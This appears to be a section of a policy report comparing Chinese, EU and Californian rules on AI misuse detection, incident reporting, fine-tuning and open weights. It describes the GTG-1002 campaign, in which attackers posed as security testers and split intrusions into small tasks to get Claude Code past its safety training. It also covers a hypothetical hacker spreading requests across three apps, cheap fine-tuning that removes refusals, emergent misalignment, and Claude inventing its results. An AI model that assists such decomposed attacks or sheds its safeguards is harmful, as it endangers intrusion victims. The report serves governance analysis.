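Chinese institutions have also studied severe risks, mostly outside the binding rules. In September 2025, a group of Chinese experts working under the CAC's guidance published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It discusses the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems. Its guidance covers firms that develop models as well as those that run services, but the framework itself sets no penalty for developers that ignore it.

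At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined Western developers in agreeing to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which ask companies to decide in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance, which include testing models by trying to make them behave harmfully. No regulator enforces either set of commitments, unlike the safety frameworks under SB 53.

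In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also trains models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the closest Chinese counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Their framework for managing the risks of frontier models analyses each risk in terms of where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible.

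The laboratory has also applied the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, and AI research without human control. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk. None of the models crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. A paper of the same title by Liu, Yu and colleagues (February 2026) updated the tests in five areas, including hacking and a model's ability to copy itself.

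This work shows that Chinese researchers can carry out capability evaluations and take the results seriously. The filing standard could be changed to include such tests, and the committee already has access to developers who could help, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu all helped draft it. But China places no general duty on developers to evaluate a powerful model before using it internally, or to tell the state what they find.

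## Who can detect and stop misuse of a running service

A developer can test how its model could help someone cause harm. Once the public can use the model, somebody also has to notice when a user is trying to cause harm and stop them. This is easiest when the company that trained the model also runs the service. It is harder when an integrator runs it, because each firm then sees only part of what happens.

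### Controls on a running service

| Control | Developer runs the service | Integrator runs the service over the API |
|---|---|---|
| Account identity | Developer has users' contact and payment details | Integrator has them; developer knows the integrator |
| Logs of requests and answers | Developer has all of them | Integrator has its own app's; developer has those of every app on its API, unless a contract forbids keeping them |
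| Filters on requests and answers | Developer sets them | Both can set them, and a user has to get past both |
| Rate limits (caps on requests in a given time) | Developer limits each user | Integrator limits each user; developer limits the app as a whole |
| Suspension | Developer closes the user's account | Integrator closes the user's account; developer can cut off the app |
| Tiered access (more powerful or less restricted versions for approved users) | Developer decides who gets which version | Developer decides what the integrator gets; integrator can only narrow it |

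A developer that has no direct contact with users can't suspend just one of them. If it notices one dangerous user among the 50,000 pupils on the tutoring app, it can either ask the start-up to close that account or cut off the app for all 50,000 pupils. The start-up could close the account in a minute, but only after someone tells it about the problem.

A simple filter checks one request or answer at a time and can block it immediately, while logs let staff look back over weeks of requests and find patterns that no single request would reveal. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that OpenAI has used this kind of monitoring to stop automated scams, influence operations and malware campaigns that relied on its models.

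OpenAI plans to reserve GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, a form of tiered access. An integrator that builds on the ordinary version can't offer those abilities to its own users, however much it trusts them.

This form of control works only while OpenAI hosts the model, because it depends on checking who is asking. It also depends on approved testers protecting their logins, since anyone who uses a shared or stolen login gets the tester's level of access.

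### One user, three apps

Suppose a man wants to break into a hospital's computers and steal patient records. He asks a coding app to help write a program that lists the machines on a network, which network administrators also need. He asks a translation app to translate a polite email from a supposed supplier into the hospital staff's language. He asks a tutoring app how hospitals usually store their records. All three apps call the same model through its developer's API.

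Each app's provider sees one account and one harmless-looking conversation. The tutoring app's provider might find the question slightly odd for a pupil, but plenty of people are curious about hospitals. None of the providers has any reason to contact the other two, and the man may have registered with a different email address each time.

All three conversations pass through the developer's servers, but each arrives in a different customer's traffic. An integrator can attach a code to each user's requests so that the developer can tell that integrator's users apart, but the man would have a different code in each app. The developer could still connect the conversations if, for example, he named the hospital in all of them, but it would have to search across its customers' logs, and its contracts may not allow that.

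A regulator would see nothing at first. In China, once something prompted officials to look, they could learn from the registration records that the three apps use the same model. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to supply data and technical help during inspections, so officials could then connect the three conversations. The EU and California laws on AI models give regulators powers over the developer but not over the three apps. The police would have to obtain the apps' records through an ordinary criminal investigation, probably after the hospital had discovered the break-in.

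### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Attackers have already divided up a project in this way, though within a single company's service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, the company's name for a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations and copy their data. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group succeeded in a handful of cases.

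The attackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They used software that broke each attack into small technical tasks, so each request looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Claude's safety training did not prevent the attack. Its sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Anthropic then spent ten days working out how far the campaign extended. It closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its filters for cyberattacks and began work on systems to detect automated attacks earlier.

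Closing an account stops an attacker from using the model, but it does not remove them from a victim's network. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 had passed its network access on to other teams, so the warnings to victims may have mattered as much as the bans. Anthropic could also see only what people did with Claude, so it would not have known if the group moved to another company's model.

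When the report appeared, some security researchers doubted that the model had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. They also complained that the company had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, for others to check. The report does not name the victims or give the evidence for blaming China. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check what it produced.

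These doubts are more about how capable the model was and who used it than about whether Anthropic could stop the accounts. Anthropic could stop them because it was both the developer and the service provider. If GTG-1002 had used another firm's coding app, Anthropic would have seen a burst of requests within that firm's traffic and would have needed the firm's help to find the people behind it.

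Such cases now seem to be common. The online catalogue Malpedia attaches 37 labels like "GTG-1002" to a later Anthropic report on misuse, published in September 2026.

### What Chinese providers must do about misuse

China's rules make a service provider collect more information about its users than Western rules usually do. Although the Interim Measures don't require real names, the deep synthesis rules require a provider to verify users' identities, for instance by mobile phone number or identity card number, and bar it from letting unverified users publish information through its service. Chinese phone companies register numbers under customers' real names, so a number normally identifies a person. In the three-app case, the man might have given the same number each time, which officials could use to match his accounts.

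Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider can warn a user who breaks the law, limit what they can do, or suspend them. It must also keep the relevant records and report the case to the authorities.

But Article 11, in the translation on AGORA, forbids providers to illegally retain conversations that identify a user or illegally pass them to others. That makes it risky for the providers of three apps to share information about a customer who might be innocent. China's labelling rules, however, require providers to keep records in one situation. According to Mondaq's *China's Key Developments in Artificial Intelligence Governance in 2025*, a provider may give a user content without a visible AI label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then record who asked for it and keep that record for at least six months.

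In September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, issued a more detailed guide to emergencies. The guide supports the Interim Measures but is not itself a regulation. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide sorts incidents into ten categories and grades them on four levels, based on the importance of the service or data affected, the loss to business and the harm to society. A large-scale AI disinformation campaign that threatens national security would be at the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be one level down.

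Under the guide, providers should prepare for incidents with a response team, training and drills. They should then monitor requests and answers in real time and set up automatic alerts. If an incident occurs, they may have to suspend the service or retrain the model.

Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025) summarises the reporting rule as immediate reports for the top three levels and routine reports for the lowest. Mondaq describes additional conditions for an immediate report. An incident at one of the top three levels, such as a serious violation of the Core Socialist Values or a large data leak, must also meet at least one of these:

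- it has happened five times within 24 hours
- it affects more than 10,000 users
- it could have a harmful effect on society.

The first two conditions suit content that reaches many people. If an update made the tutoring app give forbidden answers to 12,000 pupils, the start-up would have to report it immediately. These conditions suit dangerous capabilities less well, because one user with good instructions may be able to cause a disaster. The third condition could cover that user, but the provider would first have to recognise what the user was doing.

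AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, notes that the guide's examples of harmful content include sharing techniques for hacking or data theft. The guide otherwise says little about severe risks and does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. That may change, since the newsletter reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to both risks.

### Shanghai's campaigns

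During Shanghai's 2025 campaign against illegal AI content, platforms removed more than 820,000 items. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that, from late April, the city's internet regulator concentrated on six types of violation, including unregistered services, the cloning of faces and voices, and tools that digitally undress people in photographs. Xiaohongshu and Bilibili also opened channels where users could report harmful AI content.

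The first phase of the national campaign that year removed more than 960,000 items and took action against nearly 3,700 accounts and more than 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*.

Shanghai reported that 17 platforms removed or blocked more than 4.87 million items and closed over 18,000 accounts between 13 May and 26 June 2026, according to MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026). That is about six times as many items and thirteen times as many accounts as in the 2025 campaign. The increase could come from more harmful content, stricter enforcement or a different way of counting. For the 2026 national campaign, OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives totals of 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. It lists misinformation,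 violent material, impersonation and content that endangers minors among the harms.

Much of this work took place on social networks and shopping sites, where people had posted AI-generated content or advertised AI tools. These platforms could see and remove the content even if they had no part in generating it. *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复*, a reply from the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation to a local legislator, gives another example. The police and other departments helped shopping platforms improve their software for spotting customers who make false compensation claims, some of whom now use fakes made with AI. The shop can check whether the goods were really damaged, whereas the firm whose model generated the picture may have received an ordinary request for a picture of a broken vase.

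### Who reports what, and how fast

The table compares the main rules for reporting incidents to government authorities. The law firm Freshfields compares the Californian and European deadlines, and Zhang and colleagues add those in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice and New York's RAISE Act.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast | About what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures, Article 14 | Service provider | Relevant authorities | No fixed number of hours or days | Illegal content and users' illegal activities |
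| China, emergency-response guide | Service provider | Relevant authorities | Immediately for serious incidents | Harmful content, data leaks, attacks on the service and other incidents |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operator | Usually the provincial office of the CAC | Four hours for incidents above the lowest level | Harm to networks, systems or data |
| EU, AI Act Article 55 and Code of Practice | Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay; under the Code, two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches | Serious incidents |
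| EU, high-risk rules from December 2027 | Provider of the high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | Immediately once a link to the system is likely, and within 15 days of learning of the incident | Serious incidents, including harm to fundamental rights |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority such as the police if danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Critical safety incidents |
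| New York, RAISE Act from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | State authorities | 72 hours | Safety incidents |

China's four-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day deadline cover different events, so they are not directly comparable. The Chinese deadline comes from general cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025. DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (2025) explains that these rules cover events, such as attacks or software faults, that damage networks, information systems or data and negatively affect the state, society or the economy. The start-up would have four hours to report a serious breach in which someone stole the tutoring app's customer records, but if a pupil used the app to write a fraudulent email, Article 14 would apply, which sets no number of hours.

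Article 14 would require a service provider to report the GTG-1002 campaign as soon as it discovered that users were breaking the law, however little damage they had done. SB 53 was not yet in force, and it probably would not have required a report anyway, because nobody was reported hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The EU's Article 55 had applied since August 2025, so Anthropic might have had to report the campaign if it had caused a serious incident there. The Code of Practice makes reporting easier for companies by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

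The Chinese duty therefore covers more everyday misuse. The American laws apply only to something close to a catastrophe, but they cover a developer's failures even when there is no public service. The drawback of a broad duty is that if every provider reported every attempted fraud, officials would have to find the few dangerous cases among thousands of trivial ones.

### Should the service provider answer for misuse?

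There is a good argument that duties on the service provider address misuse better than duties on the developer. The provider has access to the user's account and the whole conversation, and it can act without changing the model. When Google's Gemini produced inappropriate pictures of people in February 2024, Google paused its generation of such pictures while it worked on the problem. A provider also knows what its service is for, so the provider of a tutoring app can tell that a request to scan a company's network is unusual. This is harder for the developer, which receives thousands of similar requests from people whose job is to scan networks.

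The argument is weaker for small providers. Anthropic has a team that investigates misuse, and GTG-1002 still broke into several organisations before the company stopped it. A start-up with five employees has nobody to do this work, so it depends heavily on the developer's filters. Some small providers also avoid the rules entirely. In July 2024, according to Mondaq, officials in Chongqing summoned the operators of two websites that had offered generative AI without a security assessment or filing, and ordered them to stop. These operators had opened their sites even though the law already made them responsible.

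For these apps, the developer is a useful backup because its filters apply to every product on its API. Western law does not clearly require it to guard against ordinary crime. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, so a developer could comply and still ignore a small fraud ring. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks could require monitoring for large cyberattacks, but probably not for fake invoices.

Privacy can prevent both firms from seeing a pattern of misuse. A law firm may agree to use a model only if the developer deletes every conversation immediately. Filters can still check each request as it arrives, but staff can't go back over a month of requests. Anthropic had to analyse enormous amounts of data to trace GTG-1002. Zhang and colleagues cite Clio, an Anthropic system, as evidence that a company can monitor requests while protecting users' privacy. Such a system could reduce the conflict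 between privacy and detection, but it still needs to process the conversations. A contract could let the developer keep them for only a few days for this purpose, which would protect the law firm's clients fairly well but miss an attacker who spread requests over a longer period.

A duty on providers also does little to stop misuse of services abroad. Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets China block access to a foreign chatbot from within China, but this does not protect a company elsewhere from an attacker who uses the chatbot. If Anthropic is right that the GTG-1002 attackers worked for the Chinese state and used an American service, Chinese officials were unlikely to demand a report about them.

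When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, there is no service provider to regulate. Software that organisations install themselves can cause similar difficulties, even when it is not malicious. In early 2026, many Chinese technology companies and local governments began using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. A national cybersecurity body warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. Regulators controlled the risk through the organisations using the software, by restricting its use in state-owned companies and government agencies.

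## Who answers when someone fine-tunes the model

Suppose a hospital supplier fine-tunes a general model on medical records, and the tuned model later helps someone make a poison. The supplier can argue that it didn't know the model could do this. The developer can argue that its own version would have refused, and that it can't predict how thousands of other firms will modify its model.

### How fine-tuning changes the risk

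Late in a model's training, developers usually teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. Williams and colleagues review studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fine-tuning cheaply removed a model's safety training and left most of its abilities intact. Firms can also weaken safety training by accident. In one of the studies, fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets made models less safe.

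In a February 2025 experiment described in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none. Someone checking the training data beforehand would have found insecure code but nothing about humans and AI.

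Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research on cheap ways to improve finished models, such as fine-tuning them to use tools and writing software that organises their work. Most of these methods raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase.

Confirmed cases of harm from modified models were still scarce when Williams and colleagues wrote in early 2025. They suggest that harm is hard to trace to a particular modification, and that reporters covering misuse rarely check whether someone had altered the model. They think modified image models plausibly produced some of the pornographic and political deepfakes then in circulation.

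### Fine-tuning over an API and on a downloaded copy

A developer has much more control over fine-tuning on its own servers. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the API, the developer can reject a dataset about nerve agents, test the tuned model before the customer uses it, keep its usual filters running, and withdraw the model later. These checks sometimes fail. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, and got past checks on both the training data and the model's answers.

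If a firm fine-tunes a downloaded copy, the developer has none of these controls, which makes this kind of firm the hardest for others to control. But Williams and colleagues point out that having the weights may make the firm better able than an API customer to find and fix the problems it causes. It would still need the will and the skill to do so.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act does not specify when the modifier takes on the developer's duties. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines saying that a downstream modifier becomes the developer of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model as an indication of such a change.

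The rule does not apply to a developer that fine-tunes its own model or hires someone else to do it. The Commission treats the result as the same model, so the developer's existing duties continue. If a customer requests fine-tuning through an API, the Commission decides case by case who has modified the model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. That factor suggests the developer is the modifier, because the altered weights stay on its servers.

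For the earlier example of a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. To compare a typical fine-tuning job with this threshold, we can use a common estimate of training compute, *6 × N × D*. *N* is the number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training data. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the weights, which gives the 6.

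Suppose that the model has 70 billion parameters and a firm fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of 75 long novels. The cost is

6 × (7×10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2×10^18 FLOP

This is over two million times less than 10^25. To reach the line, the firm would need about 24 trillion tokens.

In spring 2025, the European Commission consulted on a fixed threshold of about 3×10^21 FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The example would have been about 700 times below that threshold too. The Commission justifies the final, relative threshold on the grounds that processing the same data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would therefore have treated firms that modify large models more strictly than firms that make the same kind of change to small ones.

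A modifier may not know how much computing power the developer used. The developer must include the figure in its documents for the authorities, but the European Commission does not list it among the information that integrators receive. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the figure, it instead uses one third of the relevant threshold in the rules, which is 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

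| Original model | Line if the modifier knows the training compute | Line if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 9×10^23 FLOP, no systemic risk | 3×10^23 | About 3.3×10^22 |
| 3×10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 10^25 | About 3.3×10^24 |
| 6×10^26 FLOP, systemic risk | 2×10^26 | About 3.3×10^24 |

For the largest model in the table, the threshold is 60 times lower if the modifier doesn't know the model's training compute. A company planning a very large modification therefore has good reason to ask the developer for that figure, though the developer may want to keep it secret from competitors.

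A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the European Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the Article 55 duties.

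The Commission can also consider a firm to be a model's developer even if the firm hasn't changed the model. This happens if the original developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use of the model in the EU, but the firm builds it into a product for the EU market.

### What the one-third rule misses

The rule applies to a company that continues training an open-weight model on a huge scale, for instance to make it much better at hacking. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large now. It expects the number to rise as modifiers use more computing power, and it may change its approach.

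The rule misses changes that take little computing power, including the removal of safeguards. Computing power is a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned, but a poor guide to whether it will still refuse a dangerous request. The rule also misses improvements that need little or no training, such as better software around the model. And several firms could modify a model one after another without any of them using a third of the original computing power.

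The guidelines leave the European Commission some room to act against small modifiers. The one-third threshold is only indicative, and removing the refusals from a very capable model could significantly change its systemic risk. But the Commission has also told companies that they become developers "only in exceptional circumstances", and it ties those circumstances to the one-third threshold. A small firm could reasonably argue that it had relied on this. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final decision.

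The European Commission places duties on those who make large modifications partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of at least some changes below the threshold. Removing refusals is an obvious example, since researchers have demonstrated it repeatedly. A developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk should therefore include such removal in the risk assessment that Article 55 requires.

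If the model does not have systemic risk, Article 55 does not apply, and the Act's rules for models do not require anyone to assess this danger. The modifier may still have duties as a service provider.

### California's clause on later modifications

SB 53 also counts fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but it is less clear whose computing power counts if, for example, a company downloads a model that another firm trained with 2×10^26 operations and does the same small fine-tuning job.

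*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model by the total computing power used to train it. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so the tuned model is presumably still a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who trains such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. If only its own computing power counts, the company that did the fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 24 million.

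One could argue instead that the company inherits the original total, which would make everyone who fine-tunes a frontier model a frontier developer. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, adds the computing power used for initial training and later fine-tuning. That sum is straightforward only if one company did all the training.

The narrower reading is more convincing. The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and it asked for yearly advice on keeping the definition of a frontier developer limited to those "who are themselves at the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require another law. SB 53 therefore probably doesn't cover a small fine-tuner of a frontier model.

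The choice of reading makes little practical difference to a small company, because even as a frontier developer it would have only the lighter duties, and the state could not seek penalties from it. The choice matters a lot to a large company in another industry. If a bank with $20 billion in revenue fine-tuned a frontier model, it would have no duties under the narrower reading, but under the broader one it would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish and follow a safety framework.

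Under the narrower reading, a frontier model can also exist without a frontier developer. If one firm trains a model with 6×10^25 operations and another adds 6×10^25 more, the total exceeds the threshold, but neither firm reaches it alone.

SB 53 still leaves some responsibility with the original developer. AGORA's copy of the law defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, copy, modify or combine with other software. A large developer's framework must cover how the developer reviews catastrophic risks before deployment. A review of an open-weight model would be incomplete if it ignored what people could do by modifying the model.

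SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, was more explicit. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms from both its model and the model's "derivatives", which included copies that others had fine-tuned. A modifier would have become the developer of a new model only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, so the original developer would have remained responsible for a small fine-tuning job like the one above. Critics objected that a developer can't control what strangers do with a downloaded copy.

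Newsom convened a working group on frontier models after the veto, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 came out of that process without the rule on derivatives. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would leave part of the question to a new official in the Department of Commerce. The official would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification of a model, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

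### Fine-tuned models in China

Under China's Interim Measures, anyone who modifies another developer's model and offers it to the public is a service provider, however little computing power the modification used. The provider is responsible as a producer of content even for answers that draw on the original developer's training. In the EU, by contrast, a modifier that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute has to document only its own changes.

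Article 7's requirement of lawful sources covers the modifier's fine-tuning data as well as the model it starts from.

The exemption for using a model without offering a public service applies even if a company or hobbyist has removed the model's safeguards, although using the model to commit a crime would break other laws. Courts can also hold a service provider liable over some modifications its users make. In the Ultraman case, a company was liable for helping users who shared infringing add-ons.

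The Interim Measures do not specify when a fine-tuned model needs a new filing, but registration is only for services that directly call a filed model.

| What the firm does | Likely procedure |
|---|---|
| Calls a filed model over the API and changes only the system instructions | Registration |
| Orders fine-tuning from the developer of a filed model and offers the tuned version to the public | Unclear; the firm still calls the developer's model, but its weights have changed |
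| Downloads a filed model, fine-tunes it and offers it to the public | Probably a new filing |
| Fine-tunes a model for its own staff | None |

Requiring a new filing after fine-tuning makes practical sense because fine-tuning can change the unfiltered answers that the filing standard tests. A good result for the original model is therefore weak evidence about the tuned one.

A full filing requires documents about the model's original training. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model does not have these documents, and the original developer has no obvious reason to supply them. Chinese start-ups therefore have an incentive to leave the weights alone and shape the model through its instructions. That may reduce the number of models in public services whose safeguards were accidentally weakened, but it may also prevent some useful specialised models from being made.

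### Duties on modifiers, on developers or on neither

Williams and colleagues compare three ways a government could deal with the risks of modifying a model, including risks from software built around it.

A government could place duties directly on those who modify a model. They might have to register, update the model's documentation, test the modified model, restore damaged safeguards or report incidents. If a firm made a model dangerous, a regulator could then act against it without waiting for the developer. Well-meaning firms would know what the law required of them, and the state would learn from registration alone who was modifying powerful models.

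The main objection is that there are too many modifiers to supervise easily. Compliance costs might also drive small firms out of the market. Williams and colleagues worry that safety work could get worse if thousands of firms needed the same few experts.

The second option is to make developers reduce the risks of modification. Rules could require developers to test how others might make their models more dangerous, check who their fine-tuning customers are, and watch for dangerous training data. Developers could also be required to limit how much fine-tuning a customer may do, for instance to 10% of the compute used to train the original model. Many developers already take some of these steps.

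OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Such a test is better evidence about an open-weight model than one run with the model's safeguards on. But the result depends on how good OpenAI was at fine-tuning in 2025, and the company can't withdraw the weights if someone later finds a better method.

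Duties on developers have other weaknesses. They may leave the regulator with no power over a modifier who causes the danger. Developers might also ban useful modifications to protect themselves, or store customers' data for long periods to show that they had been monitoring them. Most of the controls don't work once anyone can download the weights. Williams and colleagues also describe a loophole in which a developer sets up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the developer to do. The EU guidelines may partly close it, because they treat work done on a developer's behalf as the developer's own.

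The third option is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify how liability law applies, without adding new duties. Guidance is quick to produce and lets a government try out rules before making them compulsory, but firms can ignore it. Liability can deal with risks that regulations didn't anticipate. A modifier that adapts a model to a particular field may also foresee the resulting risks more easily than the original developer. However, a victim may struggle to prove which firm was careless.

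Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for both groups immediately. When governments regulate developers, they should require them to consider likely modifications. Duties on modifiers should follow only if these measures prove insufficient, and would apply only to firms that modify a model already under regulation. Such a firm would be covered if either of these is true:

- it knowingly or intentionally made a significant change to the model's safeguards
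- it has other reasons to believe that its changes could have created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer or a large gain in dangerous abilities.

The firm would then have to register and show that its changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or that it had reduced that risk. Williams and colleagues would allow an exemption if the developer had shown that the model couldn't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

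This test addresses the main weakness of the one-third rule, because it would cover a firm that deliberately removed a model's refusals, however little computing power the firm used. It works less well for the hospital supplier, which might weaken the safeguards without realising it. A developer could give customers a standard set of safety tests to run after fine-tuning, as Williams and colleagues suggest in their proposals for guidance. The supplier would then know about the damage and could no longer claim ignorance. Neither this test nor the guidance would have much effect on an anonymous person who removes the safeguards on purpose.

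### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Who modifies a model matters less if the modification can't easily make it dangerous. A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start instead of relying on refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first used automatic filters to remove text about topics that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about these topics and equally well on unrelated tasks.

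The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. Even this attack used about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training, so a firm that succeeded with a similar attack would still be far below the EU's one-third threshold.

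The filtered models were small by current standards, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to make a weapon. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the request or through a search tool, so filters on the running service remain useful, though a person who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out.

Filtering is probably harder to apply to cyberattacks. Finding and fixing flaws in software requires much of the knowledge needed to exploit them, so filtering out that knowledge might also remove abilities that the developer's customers want.

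Only the developer can filter the original training data, because this must happen before the model is trained. A modifier can add further safeguards, but it can't repeat a training run that cost the developer millions of dollars. This is a strong reason to require developers to consider fine-tuning before they train a model, even if the law also places duties on modifiers.

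## Open weights and China's 2026 draft controls on exporting models

A developer can filter its training data and test its model before publishing the weights, but afterwards it has almost no control over the model. If the developer learns a month later that the model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can take down its download page, but every existing copy will keep working.

Open release is the hardest case for a law that regulates service providers, because there may be no service provider. A developer can publish weights without running a chatbot or an API, and someone who runs the model privately on their own computer provides no service to others. A service provider exists only if a firm offers the model to the public. Regulators can make that firm install filters and check who its users are, but someone planning an attack can avoid those controls by downloading the same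 weights for free.

Restricting open release would also have drawbacks. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company, and outside researchers can study the weights directly. Nobody can cut off a person who has a copy, which protects criminals but also ordinary users if the developer or its government later decides to restrict access.

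### What a developer that only publishes weights owes

Suppose that the developer with the 3×10^25 FLOP model closes its chatbot and its API, and only publishes the weights under a free licence.

A developer that only releases a model's weights for download would probably have no obligations under China's Interim Measures, because the weights produce no content for the public until someone runs them. The Measures also cover firms that provide a service through an API, even though they too leave the finished product to others. But an API answers each request on the host's machines, while the developer of a downloaded model takes no part in producing the answers.

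Many Chinese companies that publish weights, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also run chatbots and must complete filing for those services. Officials encounter the model during filing, but the filing standard does not require an assessment of what someone could do with the weights after fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals.

Chinese liability law is lenient too. Article 13 of the Supreme People's Court's Opinions limits the liability of people who share open-source software. This makes sense for a programmer who gives away code, since they usually earn nothing from it and can't see how strangers use it. It makes less sense for a large company that publishes weights to win customers for its other products. The company can't see what happens to the copies either, but it chose to give up that control. The Opinions guide courts in disputes, so Article 13 neither requires the developer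 to test its model nor stops a regulator from acting. An injured person may also find it easier to sue the firm that runs a service on the model, as the owner of the Ultraman rights did.

The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of the requirements that apply to closed ones. A developer need not prepare the two sets of technical documents if its licence lets people use, change and share the model freely and it publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify under the European Commission's guidelines. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

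A model with systemic risk loses this exemption. The developer in the example must therefore prepare the documents and carry out all the Article 55 duties, although it runs no service. Testing before release still works for open weights, but other duties work badly. The developer must report serious incidents, but it has no logs from downloaded copies and may first hear of an attack in the news. The duty to protect the weights from theft makes sense only until the developer publishes them. The Commission could order a recall, and websites such as Hugging Face could remove the file, but nobody could retrieve the copies on private computers.

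California's SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It defines deployment broadly enough to include publishing weights, so a frontier developer has to publish the same report for an open release as for a new chatbot. But the model in the example is below the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations, so the developer has no obligations under SB 53 for it.

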